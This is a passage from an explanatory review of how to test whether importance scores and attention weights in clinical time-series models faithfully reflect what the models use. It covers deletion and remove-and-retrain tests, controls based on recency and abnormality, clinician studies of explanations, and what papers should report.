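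Their own method, WinIT, accounts for the correlation when scoring. To score a variable's reading at hour 20, it measures how much the prediction changes when the variable is hidden from hour 20 onwards, then subtracts the change when it is hidden from hour 21 onwards. If the changes are 0.20 and 0.05, the reading's score for that prediction is 0.15. A separate model fills in the hidden readings with likely values.

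Under the usual rule for overwriting readings, replacing the 5% with the highest WinIT scores lowered the AUROC by 0.098 from about 0.81. The drop was 0.068 for Dynamask, the best competing method, and 0.021 for integrated gradients. WinIT also caused the largest drop under the other two rules, but the order of the remaining methods changed with the rule.

Integrated gradients performed poorly partly because it mostly highlighted recent hours, where the usual remedy overwrites least. Leung and colleagues suspect that the network's gradients shrink as they pass back through many steps, a common problem in recurrent networks. Gradient-based scores can therefore rise towards the prediction time even without an attention layer.

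Researchers can avoid choosing a replacement value by using artificial data in which they know which events affect the outcome. Leung and colleagues made series in which a spike changes the outcome two steps later. WinIT identified the spike almost perfectly. The FIT method, which measures only changes at the same step, missed it almost completely, although it had done well when the outcome changed immediately. Such data show whether a scoring method can find a delayed cause, but hospital records are far messier.

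### Comparisons of scoring methods in 2026

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested six scoring methods on MIMIC-IV in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*. They trained models to predict death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. For each task, they trained a recurrent network, a version of it with an attention layer, and a transformer, and scored about 1,000 randomly chosen samples.

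They used two measures similar to Fidelity+ and Fidelity−. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted probability when the important inputs are removed, and sufficiency is the fall when only those inputs are kept. They ranked methods by comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency). For example, if the probability falls by 0.30 when the important inputs are removed and by 0.10 when only those inputs are kept, the score is 0.30 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.27.

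An attention-based method did best. It beat integrated gradients in four of the six combinations of model and task where the model had an attention layer, and random scores in all six. It was also about 15 times faster than integrated gradients. Integrated gradients and Shapley values beat random scores in all nine combinations of model and task, while two popular methods, LIME and DeepLIFT, lost to random scores in three.

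The winning method multiplies attention weights by their gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a weight changed. In the six-event record, each weight times its gradient is the event's contribution, so lactate would rank first instead of fifth. Fan and colleagues' result is useful to anyone who can compute gradients, but it provides little evidence about the many published charts that show attention weights alone.

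Deletion can also understate the importance of attention in transformers. Fan and colleagues cite earlier work on self-repair, in which later parts of a network compensate for a missing input. The softmax is one source of this, because it redistributes a deleted event's attention weight to the remaining events. If those events carry similar information, the prediction may barely change.

*Temporal Island* tested five networks on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, again with random scores as a check. Its method groups a network's internal activity into patterns, each with a time span and a set of variables. This method had the highest comprehensiveness in four of the five networks. Like Fan and colleagues' study, the paper removed the same share of events for every scoring method, which makes the comparison fair. Random removal is a weak check, however, because almost any sensible rule for choosing events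 should beat it.

### Training again without the events

If half of a patient's record is deleted, the model's prediction may change because the model has never seen such a record, not because the deleted events mattered. This may also have happened when Enguehard masked the last 12 hours and when Pike removed them. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) addresses this problem with the remove-and-retrain test, which trains a new model on records with the same kind of gaps as the test data. Because training runs vary, the researchers trained five models for each scoring method and amount of removal.

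Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2022) applied the test to predictions of death in hospital in *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset*. According to an earlier version, *MIMIC-IF* (2021), they replaced between 10% and 100% of each patient's inputs with a fixed value, in steps of 10%. Replacing all the inputs is a useful check on the procedure, because an AUROC clearly above 0.5 would mean that the blanked records still contain predictive information, such as their length.

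Retraining solves one problem, but it tests a different model from the one that produced the scores. Suppose a model depends heavily on lactate. Bicarbonate often falls when lactate rises, so a new model trained without lactate may use bicarbonate and lose little accuracy, even though the original model's high score for lactate was correct. Conversely, a model may ignore lactate and give it a score of zero, while a new model would use lactate if it were available. Removing lactate then lowers the new model's accuracy, even though the original score was correct.

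When several inputs carry the same information, a retrained model's accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. A remove-and-retrain test therefore mainly shows which information can't be recovered from the remaining inputs, while a deletion test shows what a particular model uses.

### GARLIC's retraining test

Wang and colleagues checked the scores from GARLIC and three older attention models by retraining. For each patient, they kept the half of the inputs with the highest scores, the half with the lowest scores or a random half. The table shows the AUROC in per cent on PhysioNet 2012, with the standard deviation over five training runs.

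| Model | All data | Top half by score | Random half | Bottom half by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARLIC | 86.40 ± 0.86 | 85.60 ± 1.48 | 74.73 ± 6.05 | 71.09 ± 1.17 |
| RETAIN | 83.08 ± 1.11 | 77.04 ± 1.08 | 72.89 ± 5.51 | 76.23 ± 1.20 |
| IMV-LSTM | 84.02 ± 1.30 | 76.23 ± 0.32 | 75.23 ± 5.19 | 70.12 ± 3.12 |
| DARNN | 79.84 ± 1.36 | 73.92 ± 10.30 | 65.37 ± 13.23 | 67.17 ± 8.38 |

GARLIC predicts almost as well from the higher-scored half of the data as from all of it, and more than 14 points worse from the lower-scored half. RETAIN's results for the two halves differ by less than one point, so its scores hardly separate useful inputs from useless ones. On PhysioNet 2019, GARLIC reached 87.97 with the higher-scored half and 82.52 with the lower-scored half, a smaller gap in the same direction.

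The results for random halves are harder to believe. GARLIC lost almost 12 points with a random half of its inputs, whereas Burkhart and colleagues removed 40% of events at random and saw a drop of less than one point. The two studies differ in data and models, but a random half of a hospital record should still contain much of the information in the whole. The large spread between runs suggests that some of the models trained on random halves trained badly. If so, the random half is too weak a control and makes the highest-scored half look better than it should.

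RETAIN also did better with its lowest-scored inputs than with a random half. The same happened for DARNN on PhysioNet 2012 and for all three older models on PhysioNet 2019, or five of six comparisons in total. This may be chance, given the spread between runs, but another possible explanation affects any remove-and-retrain test on hospital data.

Removing the highest-scored half of the inputs, unlike removing a random half, can leave gaps that help predict the outcome. Suppose a model gives high scores to high lactate values. After the removal, lactate tends to be missing from the records of patients whose lactate was high. A new model can learn that a missing lactate is a bad sign and recover part of the lost information.

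An analyst can test whether the gaps left by removed events contain information about the outcome by training a model only on which entries remain and which are missing, as Nie and colleagues did with a grid of ones and zeros. If this model predicts the outcome better after removal by score than after random removal, the gaps left by score-based removal contain such information.

Wang and colleagues support their conclusion with a statistical test for a general downward trend in performance in the order all data, top half, random half, bottom half. RETAIN passes the test on PhysioNet 2012 (p = 0.013), although it performed better with the bottom half than with the random half. The large drop from all data to any half already accounts for much of the trend. They also tested whether the top half was equivalent to all the data, allowing a difference of 5% in AUROC. This margin is generous, since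 it is wider than the gap between GARLIC and RETAIN on the full data.

Anyone repeating the test should split only the measured entries into halves. Most cells in PhysioNet 2012 are empty, so if the split included them, the top half could contain nearly every measurement and perform almost as well as the full data for that reason alone.

### Removing events by recency or abnormality alone

Removing highly scored events may change a prediction more than removing random events, even if the scores reflect only a preference for recent or abnormal events. The decisive control is to remove the same number of events chosen by recency alone and, separately, by abnormality alone. The next table shows why, using the six-event record. It gives the risk after removing two events at once, starting from 0.50.

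| How the two events are chosen | Events removed | Risk afterwards | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest attention weight | Later heart rate, sodium | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Most recent | Later heart rate, sodium | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Most abnormal | Lactate, earlier heart rate | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Random | Average over all 15 pairs | Varies | 0.13 |

The two events with the highest attention weights are also the two most recent, so timestamps alone would identify them. Removing them changes the predicted risk more than removing an average pair, which makes the weights look faithful if random removal is the only comparison. Removing the two most abnormal events changes the risk even more, and this pair includes the lactate value that contributes most of the risk.

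On real data, the test could run as follows:

1. Fix one prediction time per patient and remove any later events. Choose in advance what share of events to remove, for example 5%, 10% and 20%.
2. Rank each patient's events by importance score, by recency and by abnormality. Add a ranking that combines recency and abnormality, and several random ones.
3. Remove the same number of events under each ranking, with the same replacement rule. If the model fills gaps with earlier values, fill them again after the removal so that no copies of a removed event survive.
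4. Run the unchanged model and record the size of the change in each patient's output, as well as the loss in AUROC and log loss.
5. Compare the rankings patient by patient, and resample whole patients to get confidence intervals.

The combined ranking is the hardest to beat. To build it, the analyst can rank events by the fitted values from the regression of the log weights on age and abnormality. The analyst should run the regression both with and without a separate intercept for each variable, since scores may do well only because they are higher for tests such as lactate. In the six-event record, the fitted values equal the log weights exactly, so the weights can't beat this ranking. In a trained network they might, and the margin would show how much information the scores add beyond time, abnormality and the type of test.

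Removing the same number of events under each ranking can remove different amounts of information. Removing the most recent events will mostly remove vital signs, because staff record them every hour, while removing the most abnormal events will remove more laboratory results. Repeating the comparison within individual variables helps, for example by removing one lactate result per patient under each ranking, among patients who have several.

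Scores that do no better than these simple rules add nothing to them. The scores may still be faithful if the model depends on the latest results, but a clinician could find the same events by sorting the record by time.

When the importance scores and the simple rules rank mostly the same events highest, removing the top events from either ranking will change the prediction by similar amounts, even if the scores contain other information. The analyst can then compare only the events on which the rankings disagree. One group has high scores although the events are old and normal, and the other has low scores although the events are recent or abnormal. If removing events from the high-scoring group changes the prediction more than removing the same number from the other group, the scores contain information that the simple rules miss.

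The analyst can use the same rankings in a remove-and-retrain test, but five rankings, three shares of removed events and five runs of each combination require 75 trained models. Retraining also brings back the problem of gaps that reveal what was removed. If the analyst removes the most abnormal values, the new model can learn that a gap marks an abnormal value. Removing the latest events causes less of this problem because it leaves gaps in the same part of every record. It is therefore better to start by deleting events from the fixed model's input, then retrain to check any large difference.

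No published study of hospital records seems to have run this comparison. Several have done parts of it:

| Study | Ways of choosing what to remove |
|---|---|
| Leung and colleagues | Highest scores from eight methods |
| Feng and colleagues | Highest and lowest scores |
| Fan and colleagues | Highest and lowest scores from six methods; random |
| Wang and colleagues | Highest and lowest scores; random |
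| Burkhart and colleagues | Most and least surprising events; random |
| Pike | Last 12 hours; random |
| Enguehard | Last 12 hours; first hours |

Pike and Enguehard both removed late data, but Pike's models had no importance scores for comparison, and Enguehard compared removing the last hours only with removing the first. The other studies computed importance scores but did not remove events by recency. None of them removed events by abnormality alone. Adding both kinds of removal to a deletion test would take little extra work, because the trained models, time stamps and values are already available.

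The closest example is *CanopyFormer* (2026), which describes a network that marks forest cover in images. The researchers trained its attention to fall on forest, but they knew that such attention might match the forest without showing what the network relied on. So they removed the patches with the most attention and compared the effect with that of removing random patches or the patches that contained the most forest. They required attention to beat the simple rule of choosing patches by forest content.

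Attention failed this test, because removing the 25% of patches with the most attention lowered the network's forest score by only 12.1%, while removing random patches lowered it by 33.0%. Removing patches chosen by the simple rule had an effect between the two. Without the special training, attention did about as well as random removal and much worse than the simple rule. The training had increased the agreement between attention and forest 22-fold on one measure without making attention a better guide to what the network used. Wang and colleagues' proposal to penalise high scores on normal values could have the same effect in a hospital model, so it would need this test too.

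## What clinicians and reviewers can conclude from the scores

A clinician who receives a risk alert can't run a deletion test. They see a risk estimate and perhaps a few highlighted events, and have to decide quickly whether to examine the patient, change the treatment or ignore the alert. Many alerts have little effect on care. The 2026 review *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* describes a study of 362 sepsis alerts in which 30% of nurses and 9% of other providers said an alert had prompted a change in management.

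### Explaining a rise in risk

Many hospital patients remain at high risk for days, and repeated alerts about it tire the staff. Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts*, therefore studied alerts about a rise in risk. They used MIMIC-III and assumed a doctor had assessed each patient 12 hours after admission. An alert followed if the estimated risk of death rose by at least half, to 0.2 or more, within the next 12 hours. They chose patients with at least 40 new events, too many for a doctor to review quickly.

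A list of abnormal results is little help with patients this sick. They may have dozens, some unrelated to the alert and some already abnormal when the doctor last looked. Hardt and colleagues tried two simple remedies. Time restriction drops all events from before the doctor's assessment. Time-diffing also subtracts the highest score that the same test had before the assessment:

new score = score now − highest earlier score for the same test

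If a patient's heart rate scored 0.6 both before and after the assessment, its new score is zero. A lactate score that rose from 0.2 to 0.7 becomes 0.5.

Hardt and colleagues' most successful method was a form of integrated gradients whose baseline is a copy of the patient's record in which every result after the assessment repeats the last one before it. The usual baseline is an average result. Suppose a patient's temperature was 100.1°F at 1 p.m., the doctor assessed them at 1:30, and the next readings were 100.2°F and 100.9°F. The baseline would have 100.1°F for both later readings.

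The record and its copy contain the same tests at the same times, so the attributions cover only the changes in value and may not add up to the rise that triggered the alert. Suppose the risk rose from 0.20 to 0.50, but would have reached 0.35 if all the new tests had returned the old values. The attributions then add up to 0.15. The other 0.15 comes from the repeat testing itself and the passage of time, and a good display would show this.

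One ICU doctor and two medical students rated the highlighted results for 40 alerts. They accepted a result if they thought it very or extremely likely to mean that the patient had got worse. In a second task, models detected acute kidney injury. The researchers defined the injury by creatinine and urine output, so they knew in advance which results should be highlighted.

| Method | Death: share of top three results accepted by raters | Kidney injury: share of top results that were creatinine or urine |
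|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Attention, new events only | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Gradients, new events only | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Odds ratio, time-diffed | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Integrated gradients with the new baseline | 0.57 | 0.55 |

Attention did only slightly better than random choice for the mortality alerts, and the confidence intervals overlapped. This is not surprising, because the attention weights applied to a recurrent network's hidden states, which mix information from multiple inputs.

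The first column of figures measures plausibility. The odds ratio, which compares how often a range of values occurs in patients who died and in those who survived, doesn't use the neural network, yet the raters liked its choices almost as much as the best method's. The alerts came from a different model than the explanations, and Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations may not be faithful to the alerts. The kidney figures are better evidence of faithfulness, because a model that detects the condition well almost has to use creatinine or urine output.

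One patient with suspected sepsis, whose risk had risen from 62% to 86%, shows why change matters. The odds ratio picked a temperature of 102.8°F, up from an already high 100.8°F, along with low urine output and an oxygen level of 100%, neither of which was new. The rater accepted the temperature and urine output as signs of higher risk, but not the oxygen level. Integrated gradients picked low urine output and two blood pressure readings, which had fallen from 72 to 55 and from 95 to 74 mmHg. Neither blood pressure reading was low enough to require emergency action by itself, but both had been normal for hours before they fell, and the raters accepted them.

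The choice of tests also affects what a clinician sees. Hardt and colleagues limited the explanations to about 40 tests that clinicians find easy to interpret. They left out RDW, the variation in red cell size, which was among the five largest contributions for Tipirneni and Reddy's patient. Clinicians will therefore not see RDW highlighted even if the alert model uses it.

### Do explanations expose a wrong model?

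The largest experiment on this question used chest X-rays. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) randomised 457 American hospital clinicians to see a model's predictions with or without explanations. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's respiratory failure. Some predictions came from a sound model and others from a deliberately biased one. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that one biased model gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. The explanations were heatmaps on the X-rays, and for this model they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

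Two smaller studies also compared AI alone with AI plus explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists assessed skin lesions. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans.

| Task | Accuracy with AI alone | Accuracy with AI and explanations |
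|---|---|---|
| Respiratory failure, sound model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Respiratory failure, biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| Melanoma | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| Brain scans | 87.7% | 88.5% |

Without AI, the clinicians in the first study were right 73.0% of the time. The biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and the explanations recovered only about 2 of these. The confidence interval for that recovery is −2.7 to 7.2 points, so a modest benefit is possible, but most of the harm remained. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two-thirds of the participants had not known that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics. Training might improve the result.

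The gain in the melanoma study was statistically significant, although 20 of the 76 dermatologists did worse with explanations. An earlier study with 116 participants, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), found no significant gain in accuracy over AI alone. The gain for the neurosurgeons wasn't significant either.

In an intensive care experiment reported in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 doctors prescribed fluids and a blood pressure drug for simulated sepsis patients, then saw a recommended dose with four explanations. One explanation ranked the five most important inputs, which is closer to event scores. The researchers made up all the recommendations, a third of which were unsafe. Doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations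 and 29% of the safe ones.

This result doesn't show that the explanations helped, because every doctor saw them. The unsafe doses were also extreme, so a doctor could recognise them from the patient's condition alone. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed where 19 of these doctors looked. The doctors looked at the AI screen more when its recommendations were unsafe (962 looks against 704), but the increase for the explanations was small and not statistically significant (94 against 75 per explanation). Nineteen doctors were too few to rule out a real difference. The doctors' ratings of how useful an explanation was were unrelated to how much they looked at it.

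*Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a 2026 review, reports hospital staff's concern that inexperienced colleagues may be more likely to follow a recommendation without judging it. In the simulation, junior doctors stopped unsafe doses about as often as senior ones (79% against 83%) and asked for a second opinion far more often. The results could be different for an alert at night, with no senior colleague nearby to ask.

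*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) includes a check that could also be used to test event scores. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the contributions among the inputs and showed doctors the faulty explanations without telling them. A harder comparison would highlight recent and abnormal results regardless of what the model used. If clinicians make the same decisions with these highlights as with the model's own, the importance scores give them nothing more than a list of results sorted by recency and abnormality would.

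Asking clinicians whether they like an explanation is a much weaker test, because they would probably approve just as much of a chart that showed only recent, abnormal results. In interviews reported in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026), heart specialists and other staff strongly supported charts of Shapley values, and many said the charts matched their experience. One clinician was pleased that the top-ranked marker was the one they would have guessed.

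Improving the wording of an explanation can even make it less faithful to the model. In *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026), language models wrote explanations of another model's predictions. A multi-step version produced text that was more specific to the patient and closer to medical guidelines than a single language model's, but it agreed less with the Shapley values of the model that made the predictions.

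### The dispute over explanations in medicine

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that current explanations are unlikely to create trust, transparency or fairness in decisions about individual patients. It recommends validating models thoroughly on both internal and external data, and cautions against requiring explanations for clinical use.

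Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that part of this criticism applies mainly to images. A single pixel has no meaning, so a doctor who sees a highlighted kidney can't know whether the model recognised a kidney. But a clinician can judge whether an entry such as a glucose level should matter, because its meaning is clear. This argument applies only partly to event scores, because a high score for a lactate of 4.8 may reflect the value, the decision to order the test or information from other events.

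*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (2026) makes a more limited case for explanations, conceding that they can't reliably reveal when a model relies on a misleading association. Its main evidence is a study in which radiologists with AI support were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when they also saw heatmaps. Both points fit Jabbour and colleagues' results, in which explanations slightly improved clinicians' accuracy with a sound model but didn't protect them from a biased model's errors.

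Importance scores are easier to justify when developers and reviewers use them to find faults, because they can look at thousands of patients, change the model and run it again. Cinà and colleagues point out that developers can discard a medically implausible model before anyone spends money on a clinical trial. Hardt and colleagues found something odd in one patient, whose breath volume of 500 ml was normal but raised the estimated risk. Staff often set ventilators to exactly this volume for sicker patients, while patients who are improving may move to a setting where the volume varies.

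*Reliable Automated Triage in Spanish Clinical Notes* (2026) shows how to search for faults systematically. Its system flags notes that suggest a possible HIV infection and refers uncertain cases to a person. The researchers compared the importance of words in the uncertain cases with their average importance in the validation data. Words such as "schizoaffective" strongly influenced the uncertain cases but had almost no influence in validation. Reviewers of an event model could compare average scores between hospitals in the same way.

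Scores can also help reviewers find leaks, which are inputs that reveal the outcome. For example, an order for comfort care predicts death in every hospital, so testing the model at another hospital wouldn't expose the leak, but a list of the highest-scoring events might. The reviewer then has to find out when staff enter the order. Retraining without the order shows how much the model's accuracy depended on it, but a drop in accuracy doesn't prove a leak, because removing a legitimate predictor would also cause one. A list without suspicious events doesn't rule out a leak, because the scoring method may have missed it.

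### How papers from 2026 describe attention

In *TA-RNN-Medical-Hybrid*, Jafari, Zamanifar and Farhadi (2026) present a model that predicts death from the diagnoses at a patient's successive visits. They write that its attention "consistently emphasizes clinically critical periods", such as visits before a deterioration. They illustrate this with representative patients but report no deletion test. They also describe the explanations as faithful because the model itself produces them.

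Jafari and colleagues' formula for the importance of a diagnosis doesn't support that description. It multiplies the attention weight of the visit by the length of the vector that represents the diagnosis. They computed nearly all of these vectors before training, without using outcomes, and kept them fixed. Suppose two diagnoses have vectors of length 10 and 8. The first will score higher at every visit where both appear, even if only the second predicts death.

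The formula also affects their other findings. If a patient has both diagnoses at every visit, the two scores rise and fall together, because only the visit's weight changes. Jafari and colleagues add up the scores over visits and conclude that severe chronic diseases contribute disproportionately to the risk. But a diagnosis that appears at more visits has more scores to add up, so chronic diseases would tend to rank high anyway.

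*Multimodal spatiotemporal graph convolutional attention network for dynamic risk stratification* (Zhao, Hu and Fang, 2026) describes a model that estimates risk during rehabilitation from rare diseases. It cautions that the model's attention patterns show "model focus rather than definitive causal importance". Twelve specialists rated 100 attention maps on a scale of 1 to 5, with averages of 3.82 for clinical relevance and 2.31 for the potential to mislead. These ratings measure plausibility, but asking about the potential to mislead is unusual and useful.

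Zhao and colleagues include this caution under a chart but don't keep to it throughout. They note that recent measurements "naturally" had higher weights, while a first heart examination and a baseline assessment kept theirs, and they suggest that the model had appropriately recognised the lasting value of these early events. In their discussion, they say that the weights offer a transparent rationale for predictions. That is a stronger conclusion than the caution supports, so the sentence under the chart doesn't help readers much.

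In *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning*, Taparugssanagorn, Särestöniemi and colleagues (2026) call Shapley values and attention complementary ways to interpret their models, and state that their comparison is not a clinical validation. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, Wang, Song and Wang (2026) warn that attention weights are not importance scores for inputs. Yet they also say that an attention model identified which earlier drug infusions most influenced its estimates, a claim that would need a deletion test to support it.

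### Four claims and the evidence they need

The patient with an estimated risk of 80% and a highlighted lactate of 4.8 can illustrate four sentences that a report might contain.

The weight and the number of events that share the total weight are enough to support the statement "The model gave this lactate result a high weight." If earlier layers mix information from different events, the report should attribute the weight to the result's position in the record.

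To claim that the model's estimate depended on a particular lactate result, the analyst needs to test deleting that result from the patient's record. If the estimate falls from 80% to 65%, for example, the report can state both numbers and say how the analyst removed the result. Changing the value to 1.0 while keeping the test in the record would show whether the value matters. If the patient has several similar lactates, the analyst should also remove them together. To claim that high scores generally identify events the model's estimates depend on, the analyst needs to compare the scores with recency and abnormality across many patients.

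"High lactate results help to predict death" is a claim about patients, so one model's scores aren't enough to support it. Testing it requires comparing models trained with and without lactate values, preferably of several kinds and in several hospitals, with a gap between the last input and the outcome. *A Global and Local SHAP-Driven Interpretable Framework for Early Hospital Admission Prediction* (2026) warns that even Shapley values can shift between correlated inputs when a model is retrained. Lactate can also help to predict death even if a particular model ignores it.

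An importance score can't show that a lab result caused a patient's risk. Deleting the result changes the model's estimate but leaves the patient just as ill. Hardt and colleagues use the example of norepinephrine, a drug that doctors give to patients in shock. Its use is therefore associated with a high risk of death, although the drug lowers that risk. A perfectly faithful score could show that the drug raised the model's estimate, and a clinician who read this as a cause might stop a treatment that the patient needs. A causal claim needs a randomised trial of a treatment that changes the underlying condition, or an observational study that accounts for why some patients received the treatment and others didn't.

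### What a paper should disclose

Journals increasingly expect some account of how a model reaches its predictions. Wang, Song and Wang describe interpretability as a core requirement of TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for prediction models. To let others judge its importance scores, a paper should give:

- The prediction time, the last input the model could use and the gap before the outcome.
- The exact formula for the score, including the layers and heads it uses, the set over which weights sum to one and, for post-hoc methods, the baseline.
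- Whether the scored vectors contain information from other events, and whether the score has a sign.
- How the researchers filled gaps and padded short records, and whether scores can fall on values that nobody measured.
- Whether the model that produces the scores is the one that issues the alerts, and which inputs the display leaves out.
- How the researchers chose their example patients, with results for the whole test set, including patients the model got wrong.
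- The relation of the scores to recency and abnormality, with the norm for abnormality and the number of events per patient.
- The same results for several training runs and for a model trained on shuffled outcomes.
- A deletion test with its replacement rule, compared with removing random, recent and abnormal events.
- For ratings by clinicians, the exact question, what the raters knew about the scores and how they rated shuffled ones.
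- The code and, where privacy rules allow, a table with the time, variable, value and score of every event, so that others can repeat the analysis.
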